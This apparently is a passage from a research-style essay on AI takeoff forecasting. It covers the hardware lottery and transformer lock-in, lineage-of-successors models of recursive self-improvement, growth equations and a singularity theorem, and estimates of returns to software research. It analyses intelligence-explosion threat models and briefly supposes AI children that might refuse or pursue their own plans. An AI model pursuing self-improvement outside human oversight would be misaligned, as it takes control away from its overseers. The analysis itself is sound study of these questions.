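A research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better, much as a keyboard layout can win because it suits the typists already trained on it. Hooker (2020) calls this a **hardware lottery**. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks rely on multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. The ordinary processors of the time did this slowly because they moved data through a narrow channel, so training networks with many layers was impractical. Specialised chips were too expensive without a large market.

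While neural networks lacked suitable hardware, the field favoured symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules and suited the popular programming languages LISP and Prolog. Graphics processing units (GPUs), designed to draw images for video games, can do many simple calculations at once, and in the 2000s researchers began to use them for neural networks. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats with a project a year later that did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

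This history shows a long delay rather than permanent lock-in, since researchers eventually adopted neural networks. But a delay of decades would matter a great deal to a forecast of takeoff within a few years. Those decades weren't entirely wasted, because neural networks performed worse on the computers of the time. By the standard of Liebowitz and Margolis, ignoring neural networks may have been reasonable.

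The current winner is the **transformer**, the design behind nearly all large language models. It uses an operation called attention to relate every part of a text to the others, and both attention and the rest of the network consist largely of matrix multiplication. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes the resulting feedback. A design that trains efficiently on GPUs attracts more benchmarks, better tools and more investment, until its dominance looks like a theoretical necessity. Chip designers then build for it. *Atik* (2026), for example, presents an accelerator specifically for the two operations that take up most of a transformer's time, while some earlier open-source accelerators were optimised for older image-recognition networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that such specialisation could leave text diffusion neglected. (A diffusion model starts with a rough version of a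 whole passage and refines it, instead of writing one word after another.)

Hooker describes capsule networks, a computer vision design that was poorly suited to existing AI hardware. They were meant to handle rotated objects and the relations between parts better than standard networks. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and other AI chips, so their developers had to compete with highly refined standard networks on hardware built for those networks. By Hooker's figures, creating a new chip instead would have taken two to three years and typically cost $30–80 million.

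Software can make AI research less dependent on one chipmaker but more dependent on one architecture. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) describes a program for computing attention that runs efficiently on chips from different manufacturers, and a popular system for running language models now uses it by default on AMD's GPUs. The program makes it easier to leave the leading chipmaker, but it also gives the transformer another well-optimised tool that rival architectures lack.

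Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that the current approach also has a large lead in money and expertise over any later competitor. It predicts that this approach will keep attracting most research investment because alternatives take longer to pay off. Researchers' attention can shift quickly. At ACL, a leading conference on language processing, the number of papers on large language models rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025, according to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) finds that AI research as a whole moved from improving model architectures towards reasoning, agents and safety between 2020 and 2025.

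These figures show concentration, but researchers would also concentrate on the transformer if it were simply the best design. The DeepMind report says that it knows of no alternative, mature or new, that comes close to competing. That could be because the transformer is best or because nobody has developed the alternatives far enough to find out. Hooker likewise acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

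### Are language models a dead end?

Several prominent researchers believe the field is on the wrong path. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that large language models won't reach human-level intelligence. He thinks AI needs a "world model" that learns how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, and can predict the results of its actions. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that works on this. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that language models are a dead end because they learn to imitate people instead of learning continually from the results of their own actions.

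François Chollet created the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. In a 2024 interview, also with Patel, he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards general intelligence by perhaps five to ten years, partly because language models had drawn attention away from everything else. He has since co-founded a company that combines neural networks with program synthesis, a search for short programs that solve a task.

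One of LeCun's arguments implies that language models should fail at long tasks. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a 1 percent chance of introducing a fatal error, and the errors are independent, an answer of 500 tokens is correct less than 1 percent of the time. But Claude Opus 4.6 completed about half of METR's twelve-hour software tasks, which usually require far more than 500 tokens. It probably succeeded because errors aren't fatal when an agent can run its code, see that it fails and correct it.

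Chollet's own test, ARC-AGI, was also less of an obstacle than it first seemed. OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason, scored about 76 percent on the first version in December 2024, while the earlier GPT-4o had scored about 5 percent. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. A defender of his earlier view can reply that plain language models needed an addition like o3's extensive search through chains of reasoning, which makes the disagreement partly about what counts as a language model.

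The results of 2026 are strong evidence against the claim that language models have already reached their limit. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI research is locked in, because a locked-in technology can keep improving. In Arthur's second case, A rises from 10 points to 19 without stalling, and its users cannot tell that B would have given them 31. A different approach could therefore still do better, as LeCun argues, even if he is wrong that language models are a dead end.

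### How the field has changed course before

AI researchers have abandoned a dominant approach several times. The switch to deep learning (neural networks with many layers) in the early 2010s fits the idea that a field needs outsiders to change approach. A small group of academics had kept working on neural networks while most of the field preferred other methods, and the GPUs they needed came from the video game industry. In 2012, a University of Toronto team used two of these GPUs to win ImageNet, a large image-recognition competition, by a wide margin.

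The change from recurrent networks to transformers in 2017 was different. A recurrent network reads a text in order, and each step depends on the one before it, so it can't make full use of a GPU during training. The transformer processes all positions at once. *Attention Is All You Need* introduced it, and most of the researchers involved worked at Google, which had recently built its translation service on recurrent networks. The transformer didn't require new chips, data or tests. Attention was also familiar, because researchers had been adding it to recurrent networks since 2014. The paper's best model trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs and beat the previous record for translating English into German. Later measurements also found large gains in training efficiency.

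Reinforcement learning on reasoning required even less upheaval. OpenAI released o1, its first model of this kind, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a similar model four months later. Both companies kept the transformer and its pretraining and added another stage of training. DeepSeek was not one of the leading American companies, and its paper helped the method spread, but OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning on reasoning.

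The two later changes improved results quickly and used equipment that researchers already had. In landscape terms, the better design was close by and uphill. These changes show that the field can change details of its current approach, but not that it could adopt a design that does worse at first and runs badly on GPUs. The shift to deep learning is the best evidence that it could, but that shift took decades and depended on chips built for games. A new approach might have an easier start today, since investors now fund companies such as LeCun's, but it would also have to compete with deep learning, which is far more developed than the approaches it replaced.

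### Would automated research loosen the lock-in?

If AI systems take over much of the research, they could make neglected ideas cheaper to test. Suppose a small experiment costs $900 in researchers' time and $100 in computing. If automation cuts the cost of researchers' time to $100, the total falls from $1,000 to $200, and a laboratory can test five times as many ideas on the same budget. Now suppose a large training run costs $1 million in researchers' time and $99 million in computing. Even if the researchers' time became free, the total would fall by only 1 percent. Automation would therefore help most with early tests and least with the expensive runs needed to show that a new design can compete with the transformer.

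It could also change which parts of the system are hardest to replace. Typists couldn't easily relearn the keyboard, so manufacturers adapted to them. In AI, both the existing software and the existing chips suit the transformer. Coding agents could quickly rewrite software for an unusual design, but they can't turn a data centre's GPUs into a different kind of chip. The software may also become a new source of lock-in. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes a "software engineering lottery", in which existing skills, code and working environments help determine which forms of AI-run software development succeed.

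In other sciences, research that uses AI tends to concentrate on fewer topics. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined about 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published roughly three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics was about 5 percent smaller. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) finds that in most fields, the five most common topics' share of papers is 20 percentage points higher among papers that use AI than among the rest. This may be partly because AI methods work best on topics with plenty of data. Scientists who use AI would then cluster on those topics even if it hadn't changed anyone's mind about what is worth studying.

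Evidence about language models is less worrying. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measures how much the vocabulary of papers differs within a field. This diversity barely changed in physics and mathematics after 2022. It seemed to fall sharply in the health and life sciences, but the fall largely disappeared once the researchers removed 105 standard phrases. Computer science is more relevant to AI research, and the paper describes it as coalescing around areas such as deep learning and generative AI. The success of those methods could explain this even if researchers never asked a language model for advice.

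These studies mostly concern people who choose their own topics. A fully automated laboratory would depend more on the variety of ideas that its models produce. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), experts rated a language model's ideas as more novel, on average, than those of human researchers. But when the model generated 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. Even if an idea is original, repeating it does not widen the search.

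Newer models may be more varied, but some of the narrowing seems to come from how developers train models. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) tracked which topics models emphasise when they discuss climate change. They found that the range of solutions narrows during post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Specialised models kept a broader range, so a laboratory could probably recover some of the lost variety.

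Automated reviewers could narrow the search further. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, had two models grade journal articles. Gemma 3 27B gave relatively higher scores to machine learning research than GPT-OSS-120B did, so at least one of them must be biased. A laboratory that uses one model for every review applies the same bias to every idea, whereas a journal that asks three people gets three different sets of biases.

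In Arthur's model, lock-in takes longer when adopters' preferences are stronger and more varied. In the example with six people, a preference is worth 2 points and lock-in takes nine adopters on average. If preferences were twice as strong, a technology would need a lead of five, and lock-in would take 25 adopters. If everyone had the same preference, the first choice would lock in the technology. A laboratory run by thousands of copies of one model could come close to this case, and it would also choose much faster than people do.

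On the other hand, a laboratory can assign some of its AI agents to unpopular approaches. This is harder with human researchers, who may damage their careers by spending years on an idea that doesn't work. Arthur suggested that a central authority could fund the exploration of promising but less popular technologies. His second case shows why it should start early, when the required subsidy is 63 points rather than 380, but that calculation assumes the authority already knows B is better. In AI research, it would have to fund many candidates, most of which would fail, and each serious trial would use computing power that could have gone into improving the transformer.

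## How is takeoff modelled as a lineage of AI systems?

Most models of takeoff follow a single line of AI systems, without competition between approaches. Each system builds the next, and the model calculates how much more capable each one is than the one before. Good described such a line in 1965 but gave no way to estimate the gains in capability. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the size of these gains its central question and presented it as an open problem.

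### Returns on reinvested intelligence

An AI can use its intelligence to become more intelligent, for instance by earning money to buy computers or by improving its own algorithms. Yudkowsky calls the resulting gains the **returns on cognitive reinvestment**. He illustrates why their size matters with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially if k is above 1.

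Yudkowsky uses k as a metaphor for three views of AI. A k below 1 stands for an "intelligence fizzle", because most search problems need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. A k slightly above 1 stands for "intelligence combustion", in which AI is one contributor to a large economy and gradually raises its growth rate. A k far above 1 stands for an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI rewrites its software or acquires much more hardware and can use the gain at once, without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory.

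Progress can continue even in a fizzle. If an AI's capability grows each year by its own natural logarithm, it gains 6.9 points a year at a capability of 1,000 and 7.6 at 2,000. Doubling the AI's capability therefore speeds up its progress by only a tenth.

The speed of a chain reaction also depends on how long each generation takes. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, so it needed about 1,160 generations to double its output. This took two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came from slow secondary decays, which made the average generation last about a tenth of a second. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the reactor would have doubled its output every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

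Each view of AI growth has a historical precedent. Chess programs have improved linearly with exponentially better hardware, which fits the fizzle. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially, which fits combustion. Human evolution fits the explosion, because the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky argues against choosing any one of these growth curves as the model for AI. Since all of them occurred, he reasons, they must describe returns on different kinds of investment, and a good model would explain them all from the same underlying causes.

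Chess shows how much the kind of investment matters. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, had an Elo rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. Better algorithms allowed the later program Deep Rybka 3 to reach 3,202 with about a fifth of that speed.

A forecaster also has to decide whether a trend depends on elapsed time or on how fast researchers work. Yudkowsky once asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil why his chart of computing power continued along the historical trend even after computers had become far more powerful than human brains. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought that engineers' work produced the trend, so faster engineers should speed it up. If human engineers double computing speed every 18 months, and then start running on those computers, the first doubling takes 18 months, the next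 takes 9, the one after that 4.5, and the total never exceeds 36 months. He didn't believe that figure, but he expected research to speed up substantially. Past data can't easily settle the disagreement, because human researchers have always worked at about the same speed.

### A line of successors

A later attempt to define these returns more precisely models takeoff as a lineage of AIs. Each AI has the same fixed length of time, called a generation, to build other AIs using all its resources. Its **successor** is the most capable AI it can build in that time. If it can't build one more capable than itself, it becomes its own successor and continues the work in the next generation, so capability can stay level between generations but can't fall.

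The first AI in the lineage is its **head** and the last is its **tail**. In a lineage with capabilities of 10, 14, 14 and 20, the head is the AI at 10 and the tail is the AI at 20. The returns on reinvestment are the growth from each generation to the next, here 40 percent, 0 percent and 43 percent. A generation is a measuring interval that can be longer than one improvement takes. A fast AI might build a child that builds a better one, and so on many times within one generation, but only the best result would count as the successor.

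Self-succession makes a period of flat capability hard to interpret. If each generation lasts six months and an AI needs 18 months to build something better, capability stays flat for two generations and then jumps. Capability would also stay flat for those two generations if the AI were at a local optimum. A long project and a local optimum therefore look the same in the model until the project succeeds.

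The model is meant to give an upper bound on the returns. If even the most favourable lineage improved slowly, a fast takeoff through self-improvement would be impossible, and governments and laboratories could plan on having time to react. To make the estimate more generous, as an upper bound should be, the model makes the unrealistic assumption that every child fully shares its parent's goals. A parent can then put all its children to work on building better ones without any of them refusing or pursuing its own plans.

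The model also counts only gains from better algorithms and architectures, not from extra computing power or data, whereas Yudkowsky includes both hardware and software. This restriction makes it easier to study local optima, which are also defined for a fixed budget, but it means that the upper bound limits only progress in algorithms, not takeoff as a whole. For example, suppose an AI's capability is the square root of its hardware multiplied by its software, both start at 1, and each unit of capability adds one unit of either per year. If the AI can improve only its software, its capability grows linearly and reaches 6 after ten years. If it divides its work equally between improving software and earning money for hardware, its capability grows exponentially and reaches about 148 in the same time.

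The choice of head determines the reference lineage. In the model, the head is the least capable AI that can build something better than itself, since self-improvement could begin there. The lineage must also contain the global optimum, meaning that no possible AI is more capable than its tail.

The author later rejected the whole approach, concluding that lineage was the wrong framework and that much of the rigour was premature. The definitions are still worth examining, because anyone who measures growth in one line of systems also has to choose a starting point and decide which successor to follow.

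### The best child or the best line

Requiring the lineage to contain the global optimum excludes any lineage that gets stuck at a local optimum, although the local optima themselves remain. In the earlier row of six designs, with capabilities of 10, 14, 13, 12, 20 and 40, a system can search a distance of its capability divided by 5, rounded down. The least capable design that can build a better one is the 10. It builds the 14, which can't build anything better, so the lineage never reaches the 40 and the condition rules it out. The least capable head that satisfies the condition is the 12, which can build the 40 in a single generation.

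Choosing the most favourable lineage is reasonable when the aim is to find out what is possible, but it is a poor way to forecast what will happen, since a laboratory has to start from the AI it has. Nobody could apply the condition to real systems, because that would require knowing the best possible AI and which starting points lead to it. A suitable starting point may not exist. If no other design can build the best AI, every lineage that improves at all ends with a worse one.

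Without the condition, the model no longer gives an upper bound. Suppose a parent with a capability of 10 can build two children, one at 14 and one at 12. The first child's line ends at 15 and the second's at 40. The model follows the most capable child in each generation, so it gives a final capability of 15, even though the same parent could have led to 40 with the same resources. Early growth is also misleading, because the better line starts with a gain of 20 percent and the worse one with a gain of 40 percent.

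A true upper bound has to follow the best line instead of the best child. It can be calculated backwards from the end:

best(a) = the highest of a's own capability and best(c) for every child c that a could build

In the example, this gives 40 for the parent. This measure is similar to clade metaproductivity, which Wang and colleagues used to judge coding agents by their descendants, but it has no limit on the search budget. Calculating it requires examining every line. If each AI can build two different children, there are about a million lines after 20 generations. A single lineage is much easier to calculate because it includes only one of them.

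Harris keeps all the lines in his tree model and lets them compete for computing resources. "Fitness" in this model is the factor by which people expand or shrink a program's share of resources when they run its descendants. The **lineage exponent** of a program n is the average growth factor per generation of its whole line in the long run:

g(n) = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows

Here Z(s) is the size of the line s generations after the program, starting from 1. For example, a program might produce two kinds of children in equal numbers. The first kind's line triples in one generation and then grows by 10 percent in each later one. The second kind's line stays the same size for one generation and then doubles in each later one. The first line has 75 percent of the resources after one generation, but it is slightly behind by the third and has little more than 1 percent by the tenth. The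 first line's lineage exponent is 1.1 and the second's is 2.

Harris proves that a program's descendants can't have a higher lineage exponent than the program itself, because its lineage includes theirs. Each design choice can preserve or reduce a lineage's long-run potential. If all the exponents exist, any branch with a lower exponent than the starting program eventually loses its entire share of resources, even if it does well at first.

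This doesn't guarantee that the population improves, because the starting program might have only one line of descendants, each less fit than the last. Harris therefore considers a weaker form of the self-succession rule, in which every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a child no less fit than itself. If that chance is 10 percent and the highest reachable fitness is 2, the average growth factor is guaranteed to be at least 0.2 per generation, so the population could still shrink by 80 percent each time.

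Under a stronger condition, average fitness converges to the highest value reachable from the starting program. The condition is that every program has a fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever copies itself, and that fitness has an upper limit. The locked copies preserve a good design even when its other descendants turn out worse. If fitness matched capability, the average in the example above would approach 40 rather than 15.

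This result, though, concerns the very long run and assumes that resources can be divided without limit. Under that assumption, a line with a millionth of the resources stays in the competition and can recover later, but a laboratory that trains three large models a year would drop it. The highest reachable value also depends on the starting program, so two populations that both converge in line with the theorem can still end at different levels.

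### From generations to a growth equation

Economic models of takeoff usually replace the separate generations with a smooth curve. They start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is software efficiency, meaning how much research work AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. L is research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 percent. The exponent β (beta) is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves.

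With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this model is slower than exponential. The feedback appears once AI does the research, because better software then means more research labour. If C is the computing power devoted to research, the labour is

L = C × A

Substituting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, which can be written as k. The equation then becomes dA/dt = kA^p, where the **growth exponent** is

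p = 1 + λ − β

Growth is exponential if p is exactly 1 and faster if p is higher. (Forethought uses the letter r for this exponent.)

Many forecasts use a different figure, the **returns to research effort** (r). This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Its link to the equation is easiest to see when human researchers do the work and their number grows exponentially. Moving all the A terms to one side and adding up over time shows that A^β is proportional to the accumulated total of L^λ. With exponential growth in labour, this total rises in proportion to cumulative effort raised to the power λ. Software efficiency is therefore proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power λ/β, so each doubling of effort produces λ/β doublings of efficiency:

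r = λ/β

The conditions p > 1 and r > 1 are equivalent. Both hold exactly when λ > β, because the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β, r is λ/β, and β is positive. The extra labour from better software then more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

The two figures share a threshold but aren't interchangeable above it. The following table assumes that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months and that computing power stays fixed. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the previous one. The values of λ and β are illustrative.

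| λ | β | r | p | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 1.4 | 24% shorter | 46 months | 50 months |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.25 | 16% shorter | 62 months | 75 months |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 7% shorter | 90 months | 179 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | The same | 120 months | Never |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.9 | 7% longer | 167 months | Never |

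The first two rows have the same r, but ten doublings take 16 months longer in the second because doubling the AI workforce helps less when λ is lower. r determines whether growth will accelerate, but r alone isn't enough to work out how quickly. Near the threshold, crossing it matters less than the last column suggests. A roughly thousandfold gain takes years with an r of either 1.25 or 0.83, although efficiency goes to infinity only with an r of 1.25.

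Forethought points out that this equation describes an explosion of efficiency rather than intelligence. The amount of AI labour grows, but each AI worker is no smarter than before. Since AI could also do research that makes it smarter, Forethought regards the model as a rough lower bound on what might happen. That is fair if software efficiency can keep improving as the equation assumes, but the equation is not evidence that it can.

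The equation cannot represent a local optimum, because if k is positive, the rate of improvement kA^p is positive at every level of A. Forethought also studies the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function. Growth without limit then requires f to stay above zero at every level from the starting point up. A local optimum is a level at which f is zero, and a single one stops the lineage, however high f would be beyond it.

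The growth equation also rules out path dependence by assumption, because growth depends only on the current value of A. Two systems with equal capability must have the same future, and a system can never overtake a more capable one on the same curve. In the row of six designs, however, the system at 13 can reach 40 while the more capable system at 14 is stuck. A lineage of successors can represent this, because what an AI builds depends on its design as well as its capability, but the growth equation is easier to fit to data.

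### Why the length of a generation matters

A smooth curve also leaves out the steps in which AI improves. A new model has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can contribute to the next one. If capability A follows the equation dA/dt = A² and starts at 1, it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If it instead grows in steps, with each system adding the square of its capability to produce the next, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. Every value is finite, and so is the number of steps completed by any date unless the steps get shorter.

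Forethought therefore models a takeoff with two sequences. Aₙ is capability after n times round the loop, and Tₙ is the generation time, which is how long the nth loop takes. Its "singularity theorem" states that capability goes to infinity at a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total. Forethought calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
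- Capability grows without limit as the number of loops increases. This is the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times add up to an infinite total, only finitely many loops fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite. If capability has a limit, even infinitely many loops can't take it past that limit. If the total time is finite and capability has no limit, infinitely many loops finish by a certain date, and capability passes every finite level before then.

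Both conditions are necessary. If the nth loop takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so capability stays finite at every date even if each loop multiplies it by 2 raised to the power of its current value. If the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and capability grows without limit within that time even if the nth loop adds only 1/n. Singular growth therefore depends more on shortening the loops than on making bigger improvements. Yudkowsky's example of engineers who run on their own computers satisfies both conditions, since each loop takes half as long as the last and doubles capability.

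Real generation times almost certainly can't fall towards zero, because new chips take time to manufacture and training runs and experiments have some minimum length. If they can't, the theorem rules out singular growth, although growth can still be faster than exponential for a while. Few people expected growth to become literally infinite. Forethought notes that a model with a singularity can still fit the early part of a takeoff better than an exponential does, just as an exponential fits the early growth of a population that later levels off.

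No finite amount of data can show that either of the theorem's conditions holds, because both concern the entire future of the process. Suppose some measure of AI capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. This is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Shrinking doubling times can mislead in the same way, because they can result from bigger improvements in each loop even if the loops don't get shorter.

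This example shows how much generation time matters when growth stays finite. Capability grows by a factor of 1.5 in every generation, and the first generation takes six months. In one version, generation time stays at six months, while in the others it falls by 20 percent each generation until it reaches a minimum. The table compares the versions after 30 months.

| Generation time | Generations completed | Gain in capability |
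|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 6 months | 5 | About 8 times |
| Falls 20% each round to a floor of 2 months | 9 | About 38 times |
| Falls 20% each round to a floor of 1 month | 13 | About 195 times |
| Falls 20% each round to a floor of half a month | 16 | About 657 times |
| Falls 20% each round with no floor | Infinitely many | Infinite |

The last row reaches a true singularity at 30 months, because 6 + 4.8 + 3.84 + … adds up to exactly 30. The other rows differ greatly even though every system in the table is 50 percent more capable than its parent. The three lineages with floors have identical generation times for the first 20 months, and the differences between them all arise in the last ten. A forecaster who had measured the gain per generation and the rate at which generations were shortening would still need to know the floor.

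In the version of the lineage model with a one-month floor, capability grows by a factor of 1.5 in each of the first two six-month periods, then by factors of about 2.3, 3.4 and 11.4. Growth accelerates because later AIs work faster, and no AI improves on its parent by more than the first one did. Because the model measures capability at fixed intervals, the acceleration can give the false impression that each AI is a much better designer than its parent. The distinction matters for later growth, because speed stops increasing at the floor, while design ability could keep improving.

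Forethought considers it quite plausible that a takeoff would go through several phases. Growth starts out exponential, at a rate set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth is exponential again but at a much higher rate. In the version with a one-month floor, capability grows by a factor of about 2.3 per year at the original six-month pace and about 130 per year at the floor. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off. These phases depend on each loop multiplying capability by a constant factor. If each loop instead added a constant amount, growth at the floor would be linear.

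### Where the growth ends

The ceiling could be at very different heights. Forethought's list of possible limits includes those of intelligence itself, neural networks, the starting AI and resources. The solar system has only one of our galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow. Even the best possible silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows. A lack of training data could leave a very capable system weak at particular skills, especially those that people can't easily put into words.

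These limits have different consequences for path dependence. Every lineage faces the same limits of intelligence and physics. The limits of silicon or neural networks apply only to lineages that never move to another approach. A limit inherited from the starting AI might apply to only one lineage.

To represent a ceiling, modellers subtract a term that is tiny at first and eventually cancels out all growth. The standard example is the logistic curve:

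dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here K is the height of the ceiling, and early growth gives very little evidence of it. If two lineages have the same k but ceilings of 100 and 1,000, the one with the higher ceiling ends up ten times as capable. Yet their growth rates differ by only about 1 percent at a capability of 1, and by 10 percent at a capability of 10. Measurements of AI progress are too rough to detect the first difference reliably, and might miss the second.

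Suppose that, in the worked case, the lineage's starting design can't be improved beyond 40 times its original capability. The version with a one-month floor reaches this ceiling after about 27 months, so at month 30 its capability is 40 times the original instead of 195 times. The version with a fixed generation time of six months takes five years to reach the same ceiling. Generation time determines how soon each lineage reaches the ceiling, which is set by the designs within reach.

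Shorter generations could still help a lineage escape from a local optimum. If the only way to a better design leads through five generations of worse ones, the detour takes two and a half years at six months per generation, and few laboratories would wait that long. At one month per generation, it takes five months, so a laboratory with enough computing power could try several detours in two and a half years.

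## How much does the forecast depend on the reference lineage?

A growth equation needs a value for r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Nobody can yet measure r for AI systems that do all of their own research, because no such systems exist. Forecasters estimate r from the history of a technology that people improved, and the choice of history can determine the forecast.

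Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, computing power stays fixed and λ is 0.5. If r is 1.4, each doubling takes about 9 percent less time than the one before, and after ten doublings the doubling time has fallen to about 2.2 months. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 9 percent longer, and the doubling time rises to about 14 months. The ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take 40 months in the first case and 91 in the second. Both values of r are close to published estimates, the higher from image recognition and the lower from chess.

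### Chess, images and other software

The chess estimate comes from *Estimating Idea Production*, in which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) of Epoch AI used the records of Stockfish, a free chess program. They measured research effort by the number of tests that Stockfish's developers ran each day to check proposed changes. To measure efficiency, they converted gains in playing strength into savings in computing time. A version about 99 Elo points stronger counts as twice as efficient, because it can match the old version with half the computing time. The resulting 255 data points, from 2013 to 2024, were enough to fit the growth equation with an allowance for random jumps.

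The researchers had much less data for four other kinds of software. Two of them, computer vision and reinforcement learning, are part of AI. The others are linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, and SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. For each, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement over the whole period, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. They started with a very wide range of possible values for r and narrowed it using that single observation.

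| Software | Period | Estimate of r | 90 percent interval | Doubling time after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 | 12.5 months |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 4.7 months |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 2.1 months |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.7 months |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 0.5 months |

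The chess interval is an approximation based on the standard error of 0.15. The last column again uses a first doubling of six months and a λ of 0.5. The estimates differ widely between domains, but each is also very uncertain. The interval for computer vision alone allows a final doubling time from less than one month to about 13 months.

Some of these figures also have little evidence behind them. The starting range for r had a median of exactly 1, so an estimate near 1, such as the one for linear programming, may partly reflect that starting range. For SAT solvers, the researchers inferred a two-year doubling time for the algorithms from the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware and a statement in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

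The method of calculation can matter as much as the domain. A common shortcut divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew at 55 percent a year and its testing at 23 percent, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the value fitted to the same program over the same years. The shortcut works best when both quantities have been growing steadily for a long time, and Stockfish's hadn't. With an r of 2.4, the doubling time after ten doublings would be 0.8 months, compared with 12.5 months using the fitted value.

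Erdil and colleagues found a much lower r, about 0.25, for the productivity of the whole American economy. But they couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Researcher numbers and productivity had risen so steadily together that 66 years of data carried about as much information about their separate effects as three independent observations.

Forecasters disagree about which field's history to rely on. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the most weight to chess because its data are best, and treats the chess result as weak evidence against runaway growth. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, prefer computer vision because it is closer to the AI systems that might automate research. They raise the vision estimate from 1.4 to a range of about 1 to 4 to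 allow for gains that the vision data leave out, such as better fine-tuning and new capabilities. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers with a fixed amount of computing power can't keep running bigger experiments.

Both preferences are reasonable. More chess data wouldn't settle the disagreement, which is about whether improving a chess program resembles improving a language model. Even Eth and Davidson's reduced range includes both slowing and accelerating progress. With λ still at 0.5, an r of 0.5 would lengthen the doubling time to 16 years after ten doublings, and an r of 2 would shorten it to about one month.

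### Estimates for language models

Language models are the most obvious reference for a takeoff that starts from language models. Ho and Whitfill estimated r for them in two ways in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. In one, they measured research effort by the number of published papers on language processing, and the central estimate was above 1 and higher than the one for computer vision.

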